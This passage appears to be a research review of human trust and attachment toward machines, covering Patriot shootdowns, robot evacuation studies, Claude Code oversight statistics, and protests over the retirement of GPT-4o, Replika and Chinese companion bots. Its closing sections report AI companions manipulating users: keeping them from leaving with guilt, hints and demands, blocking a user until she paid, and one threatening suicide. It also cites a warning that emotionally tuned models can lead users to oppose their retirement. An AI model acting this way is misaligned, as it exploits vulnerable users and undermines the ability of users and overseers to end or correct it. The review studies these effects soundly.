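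Their training also discouraged them from doubting the system. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that they had not practised spotting false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. But the crew believed it was a missile, and waiting would have let it get closer. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

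The F/A-18 shootdown is a clearer case of people failing to stop an automatic process. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, commanders left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but in automatic mode the launchers would fire once they were ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and hit Lieutenant Nathan White's jet.

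*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports a different account from Central Command's summary, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre deliberately ordered two launches. Two radars of the same type, running similar software, can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

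If Central Command's account is right, the operators believed the machine too readily, but if Hawley's is right, the officer had forgotten or never knew what mode his batteries were in, and a more sceptical man could have given the same order. Under either account, someone could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to abort it and recommended a reprimand for the officer, but Hawley considered this hindsight. Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody.

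The crews had some reason to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements of real Iraqi missiles. American units fired on 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft. If the system misclassified one friendly flight in 20,000 as a missile, it would produce about two false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An operator who believed every alarm would be right 82% of the time and might go through a short career without seeing the system fail.

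But all nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles. The Tornado was the only target that American units engaged as an anti-radiation missile, and the classification was wrong. The Patriot's reputation came from engaging ballistic missiles, but its crews also trusted it to identify anti-radiation missiles.

Hawley writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that operational tests had repeatedly shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that this information never made it into the crews' training. He describes the result as automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automation that leads people to monitor it poorly and accept its recommendations. The Army also placed inexperienced people in key posts and drilled them in routines. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003),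 officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly aircraft after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

Workload was also part of the problem, mostly because operators had too little to do. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at staying alert through long periods of boredom, and when an emergency comes they have no time to rebuild their picture of the sky.

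Trust and obedience are hard to separate in this failure because the Army had instructed its crews to trust the system. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what they had been taught. In the simple model of the decision, the crews saw almost no risk in letting the system fire and thought that stopping it might be fatal. They would have fired even if they had felt no reluctance to stop the machine.

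The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley reports that trainees now learn to question the system's classifications, but he doubts that people can supervise a nearly autonomous weapon reliably. In his view, if a crew lacks enough training, the system is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the manual's rules on human control.

### Following a robot that has already failed

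Patriot crews seldom saw their system make a mistake. Alan Wagner and his colleagues at Georgia Tech wanted to know what people would do if they had just watched a machine fail. In their study, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot controlled by a hidden researcher led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot guided them badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes it going into the wrong room and circling twice before finding the right one.

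The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot's directions rather than leaving through the marked door they had come in through.

Only 13 of them had seen the robot fail, so the result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 21% among such people. Even that rate would be low, given that the researchers had expected people not to follow a robot that had already proved unreliable.

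The researchers tried harder to discourage another 16 participants from following the robot. Some watched the robot break down and heard an experimenter confirm the failure. For others, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency itself. According to R&D World, 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot's directions, two stayed beside it and three left through the marked exit. Robinette's remark in the Georgia Tech release that "all of the volunteers" followed the robot is therefore true only of the main experiment. Of the six people the robot sent to the dark room, two went there, two waited with the robot and two left by the marked exit. Seeing the robot make a mistake during the emergency deterred more people than seeing it make one minutes earlier.

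Following the robot may have been reasonable. There was smoke in the corridor back to the entrance, and a robot with a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" might well lead to a safer way out. Several participants mentioned the sign when they explained their choice. A robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room may still have correct information about fire exits. The researchers suggested that people had treated the robot as an authority figure.

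People have been much less forgiving of robots' mistakes in simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people online to find their way out of a virtual maze against the clock, twice, with or without a robot guide. When the robot guided them badly in the first round, the share who said they trusted it fell by 53%. People's stated trust closely matched their decision whether to use the robot again.

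Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), reports a later virtual evacuation in which the robot sometimes made a mistake beforehand, and a crowd sometimes ran the other way. A single robot either led participants all the way out or pointed them on to another robot. The shares who followed were:

| | Led all the way | Passed from robot to robot |
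|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

The robot's past mistake mattered less than the behaviour of other people. Participants in the Georgia Tech building were alone, with no crowd to suggest that the robot might be wrong. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found in another simulation that people were more likely to follow a robot whose directions differed from the crowd's movement if the robot explained them.

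Physical experiments have since confirmed that people follow robots in an apparent emergency. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues exposed 112 unsuspecting participants to a smoke alarm, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) analyses one condition of this research in detail. In that condition, the robot first led people to their desks without any staged failure, and two of 14 people did not follow it during the emergency. These results do not replicate the most surprising part of the 2016 experiment, and nobody appears to have published a physical experiment that does. Wagner describes his group's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical robots as having "mixed results".

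Following a robot may not require trust. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people whether they would do what an unfamiliar robot told them, and why. In a fire, 94% said they would follow it, but only 26% would hand over an identity document and 32% would unplug another robot's internet cable. These differences suggest that compliance did not depend mainly on how far people trusted the robot. One participant explained that in a fire "my only option is to follow". Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that an act shows trust only if the person feels both at risk and free to choose, and that people in a burning building may not feel free.

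The situations were imagined, and people may be wrong about what they would do. But the criticism applies to the 2016 experiment, where the researchers asked participants whether following the robot showed that they trusted it. That question could have prompted people to name trust when they had felt lost, hurried or obliged.

As Robinette and colleagues point out in their maze study, an evacuee cannot take control of the robot and can only choose between its directions and their own judgement. An operator with a stop button can also shut the robot down, but first has to notice that something is wrong. People can fail to notice even if they feel no affection for the robot. In pilot tests for the maze, some participants followed an endlessly searching robot for more than 15 minutes before they realised it had failed. Others watched it drive repeatedly into a wall and did not understand that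 this was a fault.

### Whether human traits increase trust

Trust and emotion may still be connected if fondness for a machine makes it seem more reliable. Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested part of this idea in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014) with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with the name Iris, a female gender and a human voice.

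In a driving simulation that ended in an unavoidable collision, people in an autonomous car called Iris reported more trust in it than people in a nameless autonomous car, and their heart rates rose less in the accident. They also blamed the car less, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*. Bownds (2014), in *Wave of the future*, notes that the voice also made people like the car more. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says General Motors funded the research because carmakers wanted to know whether people would hand over control.

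The experiment measured trust, but not whether drivers would take over. Taking the wheel could not have prevented the collision, and the behavioural measure was how startled people looked. Someone who stays calm in a crash might be slow to take over when it would help, but might also steer better than a frightened driver. Participants had known Iris for only a few minutes, so the study did not measure attachment either. Iris's name, gender and voice were introduced together, so it is unclear which of them made the difference.

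Later work on human-like cars has largely had the same limitation. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Intelligent User Interfaces* (2018) compared a car that talked with its passengers to one that showed the same kind of information on a screen. People rated the talking car as more trustworthy and likable, and gave it even higher trust ratings when it sounded confident. A confident voice could be dangerous when the car is wrong, but testing this would require a study in which the car makes such errors.

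Military pilots have more experience of automation and more to lose from its faults. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over the controls when the jet is about to hit the ground, and the pilot can override it. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about the system during its early years in service. The pilots generally trusted it, largely because it performed reliably and had saved lives, though many kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. Their trust seems to have followed the system's record, with little sign that it depended on affection. Research on drone crews has mostly measured their distress rather than their trust in the aircraft, so it offers no useful comparison.

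Humanlike traits probably raise people's trust in a machine they have just met. It is much less certain whether years of fondness raise that trust further, because people who have used a machine for years have also seen it fail. Many bomb-disposal technicians were fond of their robots but distrusted them.

### How often people interrupt AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as programming over many steps, now give millions of people the chance to override a machine every day. The best field data come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. By default it asks permission before actions such as changing a file, but users can let it act without asking, and they can interrupt it at any time.

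Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users auto-approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

The figures fit a change in how people supervise the agent better than growing complacency, which should make them interrupt less over time. Beginners check each step when the agent asks for approval, and rejecting a bad one does not count as an interruption. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see it going wrong. They may therefore catch no more mistakes than beginners do, but catch them at a different point. Experienced users may also set the agent harder tasks, and people who stay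 for 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the start.

Anthropic also reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show whether users are approving requests without thinking. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A user who approves 93% refuses 70 of the 1,000, and those 70 could include all ten harmful requests or none. As with the Patriot, someone who never thinks about the alarms or requests can handle most of them correctly, so only the rare cases in which the machine is wrong can show whether people are exercising judgment.

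None of these figures measures how users felt about the agent. Interrupting it is also such a mild override that even a very attached user would have little reason to hesitate.

### What it would take to separate attachment from trust

To separate the effects of attachment and trust, a study would need to measure each one, show participants a visible fault, and give them a real chance to intervene. Nobody appears to have run a study with all four elements. The Patriot inquiries examined a real fault and real decisions but did not measure attachment. The evacuation experiments had a visible fault and some measure of trust, but participants had no bond with the robot and no control over it. Waytz and colleagues measured trust and liking but gave participants no useful way to intervene.

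The study could recruit people who have lived or worked with one machine for at least several months. Researchers would first measure the bond by asking how distressed people would be to lose the machine, not just how much they like it. They would then randomly assign each person to supervise either that machine or an unfamiliar copy with the same settings and the same known record of faults. Using a copy would keep practical dependence and knowledge of the controls roughly equal between the groups, unlike a comparison of fond and indifferent owners.

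During the task, the machine would begin to malfunction, subtly at first and then obviously. The malfunction could cost participants money or ruin their work, but it would not hurt anyone. Participants would periodically estimate the chance of a serious failure. If they gave their own machine a lower estimate than the copy and intervened later with it, trust would explain at least part of the delay. If they gave both machines the same estimate but still waited longer with their own, attachment would be the more likely cause.

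The researchers could also vary what the stop button does. For some participants it would pause the machine, and for others it would erase the machine's memory of them. Fear of loss should make people slower to erase than to pause, especially with their own machine. Overtrust should delay both equally, because someone who sees no danger has no reason to do either.

Such a study would have to be fairly large. If 80% of people stopped the copy in time and only 65% stopped their own machine, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Including both kinds of stop would require more people. Most experiments in this field are several times smaller, and participants would need to have had their machines for months before the study began. This probably explains why researchers have so far studied the bond and the decision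 separately.

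## Reactions when companies change or retire an AI system

Li Linlin, a 24-year-old in China, exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days when the company behind him closed the service in the summer of 2026, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Participants in laboratory experiments lack such a long bond. But the company controlled the service, so attachment like Li's could keep it running only if users' protests persuaded the company.

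### Replika's change of February 2023

After Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Replika's maker, Luka, released an update in February 2023 that abruptly ended the companions' erotic roleplay. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the update also reached adult subscribers outside Italy and some of them took it as a romantic rejection.

After an update to Replika, the app kept running, but users said that their companion was gone or had become someone else. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, cites an earlier case study in which users treated the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. These users were evidently attached to the way their companion responded, which an update can remove while leaving the account and the app in place.

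Luka later offered some users who had joined before 1 February 2023 limited access to earlier models, according to Landes in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots*. Sympathy for users' grief could explain the offer, since it went to people who already had a relationship to lose. But Luka may also have wanted to keep existing customers, and selling the old models to new users might have prompted further action from the regulator. Italy still fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025.

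### GPT-4o's replacement, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, the people who relied on GPT-4o included some who used it for work and some who considered it a partner. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. The company does not seem to have expected users to mourn GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

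Thousands of users protested within hours when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within a day after many requests from paying customers. GPT-4o soon returned as an option for them. *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would watch usage before deciding how long to keep the older models.

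A second dispute began in late September, when the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through, regardless of which model the user had picked. Users started a petition against the switching, although it was temporary and should have given them little reason to fear losing the model. They may have objected because they lost their companion when they most wanted comfort from it, though some may simply have resented choosing one model and getting another. OpenAI explained the switching as a safety measure and kept it.

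On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back the previous August because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. According to the company, its newer models had improved personalities, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Three days before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again. This time OpenAI went ahead, and its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, confirms that it retired the model on the planned date but kept it available to software developers through the API.

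In a service with hundreds of millions of users, the 0.1% figure represents hundreds of thousands of people. It understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could use it. Petitioners objected that free users could not select the model at all, and that the system kept moving everyone else to GPT-5 until they changed it back by hand. If one user in 20 had the choice, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o, though the other 98% would still have been using something else on a given day.

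*Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because the model's potential harms were difficult to limit. OpenAI's announcement did not give safety as a reason. The company had rolled back one version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and had presented GPT-5 as an improvement because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance.

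### What the posts show about the protesters

De Freitas and colleagues treated the two updates as natural experiments. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each change. Boles gives the main results:

| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about loss that mention mental health |
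|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. The shifts were larger for Replika, the app that people use mainly for intimacy.

Negative posts jumped right after updates in two forums, two and a half years apart, which is good evidence that the updates caused the complaints. It is weaker evidence about how much any person's mood changed, because different people may have been posting. Suppose a forum had 100 posts a day before an update, 13 of them negative. If the update drew 40 extra posts a day from newcomers, all negative, and the regulars posted as before, 53 of 140 posts, or 38%, would be negative. The newcomers' distress would be real, but the regulars would be no unhappier. Tracking the same accounts before and after the update would show how much of the jump came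 from changes in mood and how much from different people posting.

Negative posts also may not come from people who were attached to the system, since someone whose code stopped working can post as angrily as someone who lost an AI partner. Posts about loss are better evidence of attachment. The ChatGPT results are harder to interpret because paying users had GPT-4o back for most of the 30-day "after" period. Some of the lasting anger may have come from free users, people who had stopped trusting OpenAI, or people who just disliked GPT-5.

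The mental health figures are alarming but hard to interpret. They are counts of terms such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which users may write about a new crisis or an old illness that the chatbot had helped with. To show that the updates worsened users' mental health, researchers would at least need to know how often the same users mentioned it before the updates.

De Freitas acknowledges that people who post on Reddit are self-selected and probably use the apps more than most. He expects the average person to react less strongly, and suspects that the reactions stem from both the apps' design and differences between users, such as having fewer friends offline. Users who didn't mind the update also had little reason to post about it. The study therefore shows how badly some invested users took the change, but it can't establish how common such users were.

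Lai examined what protesters wanted. Two researchers coded 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% showed relational attachment, such as calling the model a friend, and 13% showed practical dependence, such as having built a business around it. Nearly half of the posts showing dependence also showed attachment. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This refusal to accept a substitute points to attachment. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, about four each, so a small number of prolific users could account for much of the 27%.

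Lai also asked what made unhappy users protest together. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Posts about lost choice also expressed grief and betrayal more often (19.3% compared with 13.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Lai concludes that taking away choice turned private grievances into a demand for rights, rather than deepening people's grief.

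The contrast is less sharp than that conclusion suggests. Posts about lost choice were 1.85 times as likely as others to mention rights and 1.44 times as likely to express grief, and the confidence intervals for the two ratios overlap heavily. Complaining about a lost choice is also very close to claiming a right to choose, so a link between the two is unsurprising. Lai's most striking result is that about half of the posts using words like "forced" also demanded rights, but there were only 31 such posts, and Lai calls the result suggestive. Still, someone who mainly wants a choice will be content with an extra menu option, which is what OpenAI provided.

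Wu covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, did the coding. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the most common reasons were:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
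| Users' rights | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

Users' relationship with GPT-4o was the most common reason given in #keep4o posts, but more than 60% of the posts that gave a reason did not mention it. A post could be counted under two reasons. Outsiders, however, often described the campaign as people grieving for a chatbot. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to code were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. This low share probably makes users look more loyal than they were, because those who had happily moved to another model would have had no reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

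### The closures in China

New Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. That day, ByteDance's Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, and Alibaba's Qwen closed the features that let users build their own characters. NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken* reports that Tencent's Yuanbao had disabled similar functions a month earlier. Qwen closed its characters immediately. Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app, Maoxiang, before permanent deletion on 15 October, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

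The rules forbid services that induce emotional dependence, and ABC News reports that the companies were complying with them. Doubao mentioned only "product adjustment", according to Global Times' *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*. An analyst told the same state-run newspaper that the companies might also be cutting back on a business with limited commercial prospects. The law probably did not require Doubao to close the feature for everybody, since its outright ban on virtual partners applies to minors, and ByteDance still offers characters to other users on Maoxiang. Closing it for everybody may have been the cheapest and safest way to comply.

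Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who had exchanged 280,000 messages with her AI boyfriend on Doubao, told NDTV Profit that she did nothing but cry. Other users flooded the companies with complaints, uninstalled the apps, and urged each other to call the authorities. Some sued, according to *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By mid-August the platforms had not responded publicly.

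The number of complaints or posts is a poor measure of how many people cared, because some who cared did not protest. 凤凰网 also interviewed Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant and used to message her AI lover when she finished work at about one in the morning. She understood the protesters' anger but saw no point in fighting big companies. She told nobody about the relationship, and at night she read the old conversations until she fell asleep.

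The reasons that protesters give are also unreliable. Many Chinese users said they were not emotionally dependent on their characters and were defending their digital intellectual property. But the rules targeted emotional dependence, so admitting to it would have supported the case for closure. GPT-4o users had the opposite incentive because a moving story about a lost friend was likely to attract attention and put pressure on OpenAI. Chinese users may have understated their attachment and GPT-4o users overstated theirs, even if their feelings were similar.

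### Trying to keep a partner running

Some users have tried to keep their companions without the company's help. In China, people exported chat records of more than a million characters and loaded them into programs on their own computers. Others refused because they thought a companion with the old memories but a new model would not be the same one. A woman surnamed Chen, who had modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend, moved it to Maoxiang and paid for a copy on a third platform. She told Sixth Tone that it never felt the same and she would gladly pay Doubao to reopen the feature.

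These attempts do not show whether users would accept an equally good substitute, because the copies are imperfect. A copy may disappoint users because it isn't the original or because its conversation is worse. Nobody seems to have tested whether users could tell an exact copy from the original, or whether they would like it less if they were told it was a copy.

Recovering a lost companion is familiar enough to ChatGPT users that *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) treats it as part of the relationship, alongside creating and maintaining a companion. The study drew on interviews, a survey of 43 people, and more than 41,000 posts and comments from the forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI.

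The campaign for GPT-4o was still active in October 2026, when its main petition had 23,930 signatures, according to IT之家, and OpenAI was about to switch off the model's earliest version in the API. Over time, supporters had asked for less. They first wanted the model back in ChatGPT, then asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group said OpenAI should at least promise not to delete the model.

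The petition for GPT-4o's weights collected only 472 signatures, though it was newer than the main petition and few people could run such a model at home. In February, a little over 30 supporters held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. Many more people had probably been fond of GPT-4o, but only a small group kept campaigning.

In October 2026, Character.ai, a platform for talking to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy and warned that it might close if no buyer wanted to run the service. Users urged each other to save their chats and characters. Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* pointed out that an exported conversation may preserve the words but not how the character behaves.

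In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said on 2 December that the platform would continue under a new owner. A judge must still approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 December. The new owner will not take over the accounts of users under 18, so younger users could lose access to their characters even if the sale goes through.

CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Character.ai had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the sale price would cover about three months of losses. Users' devotion had not made the company profitable, though lawsuits and regulatory trouble also contributed to its problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

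### Did attachment change the companies' decisions?

Some users were clearly attached in every case where a company changed or closed a service, but their protests had different results:

| Change | Reason the company gave | What happened after the protest |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Safer interactions | Some existing users later got limited access to earlier models |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | A more advanced model | Paying users soon got GPT-4o back |
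| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Little remaining use, improved replacements | The retirement went ahead |
| Doubao, July 2026 | Product adjustment | The feature closed, with no public response by mid-August |

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests in August but went ahead with retiring it in February, as one would expect if the company was mainly worried about losing business. In August it had surprised a large number of paying customers with a successor that many of them disliked. By February most had moved to newer models, and the company had given two weeks' notice. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to paying users, which also fits this explanation, though offering an extra model to everybody would have cost more. The existence of attached users cannot explain the different decisions, since there were attached users both times. Nor can the volume of protest, because Wu found that posting peaked around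 the February retirement.

OpenAI mentioned both practical needs and warmth in its explanation, but a temporary return serves the practical needs better. Six months may well be enough for people whose work depends on a model to adapt, but it only postpones the loss for someone in love with Rui. OpenAI also tried to give its new models some of GPT-4o's warmth. That would satisfy people who liked a certain kind of chatbot, but the most attached users wanted that particular one.

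Attachment and lost revenue can both be part of why a company delays retiring an AI system. In the simple model of the decision, the company may have no attachment of its own to the system (A = 0). But users who love the system may cancel their subscriptions, which adds to the company's practical loss, L. Their feelings can then delay a shutdown even if nobody at the company shares them. One member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote publicly in November 2025 that GPT-4o was poorly aligned and that he hoped it would die soon. To measure how much attachment contributed, researchers would need cancellation figures broken down by what people had used the system for. No company appears to have published them.

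The August protest kept GPT-4o in use longer. Apart from the brief interruption, the model remained in ChatGPT for 190 days after OpenAI first replaced it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes attachment a safety concern. In November 2025, during the extension, plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. If they are right, the protest may have exposed more people to harm, though the delay also benefited users whom the model comforted.

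After protests, OpenAI let paying users select GPT-4o, but it kept moving sensitive conversations to another model, which it described as a safety measure. Two decisions by one company are limited evidence, but they suggest that attached customers can more easily delay a product change than undo a safeguard. They do not show that protesters could have made OpenAI keep a model that it considered seriously dangerous.

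## Studies of people ending their own use of companion apps and household robots

People who loved GPT-4o could only plead with OpenAI to keep it running, but they could close the app or delete their account at any time. Owners of household robots can also stop using their machines whenever they like. Studies of these people come closest to observing a lasting bond and a real decision to stop in the same person. However, they are usually giving up a habit or a product, and seldom a machine that is about to hurt somebody.

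### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues searched chat logs and found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, one of the earliest generative chatbots, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer AI companions. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell. A goodbye lets the app respond before the user leaves.

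To test how companion apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye. The share of replies meant to keep the user from leaving was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

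The paper's main figure of 37% is the average for the five apps that used manipulative replies to goodbyes. Including Flourish, which used none, would lower it to 31%. If one conversation in eight contains a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, someone who opens an app four times a day would get one a little more than once a week. The researchers leave open whether developers asked for this behaviour or the models learned it in training.

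They then tested the replies on 1,161 American adults, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five tactics copied from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed |
|---|---|---|
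| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds |
| Hinted that it had one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Role-played grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Demanded an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Complained that the user was leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Said it existed only for the user and needed them | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Ignored the goodbye | 3% | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.)

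The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages. The neutral group sent only about one further message for every four people, so even a small increase is a large multiple. The most effective reply kept people for 82 extra seconds, which is still a large effect for a single sentence.

Afterwards, participants rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests they were rebuking Jessie as they left. Enjoyment and guilt did not help to explain either behavior.

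If people stay for the chatbot's sake, guilt should be the feeling that matters most. But Jessie was a stranger, and the researchers had doubted from the start that 15 minutes would be enough to produce guilt. They also found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. This is little evidence about relationships, because someone can be curious about a secret without caring who is keeping it. The researchers did not repeat that comparison with the needy reply, where how long people had known the chatbot would be more likely to matter.

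Another weakness of the experiment is that the participants had not decided to leave. The researchers told them to say goodbye, and some may have thought that Jessie's "one more thing" was part of the paid task. However, the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were going. In 43% the participant was polite about it, but one participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

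In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined using the app. Their intention to give it up averaged 70 out of 100 after the needy reply, compared with 46 after a neutral one. So pleading kept strangers for about 26 seconds but made people more inclined to leave for good. The hint, which kept people longest, did not have this effect. Someone who had been in love with Jessie for a year might react quite differently to "I need you".

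### Young adults in love with a chatbot

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had each begun a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most then shared excerpts from their chats. The researchers call this a diary study, but participants mainly chose old conversations that fitted a set of prompts, so they could leave out anything embarrassing.

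Several companions acted as if they needed looking after. One woman's companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved him, and rejected her assurances that she did. When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they quarrelled. She used up her free messages winning him back, and then had to pay for more.

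The most extreme case involved a 21-year-old woman on Character.ai. Her companion was gentlemanly at first but became possessive, and once told her to change her dress before a party. When she wanted to break up, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it was not a real person, but the message frightened her enough that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. This relationship has ended, though the threat may have delayed the breakup.

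Chen and Hiniker attribute all this behaviour to a common design that exploits people's urge to look after a relationship to benefit the product. That explanation is plausible for the quarrels that led to a payment page, but it fits the suicide threat less well. Another user had based that chatbot on a mentally ill character from a book the woman didn't know, so the threat may have come from the role it was playing. If so, the company's failure was that it did not filter out the message. The woman later said she wanted companies to filter such messages.

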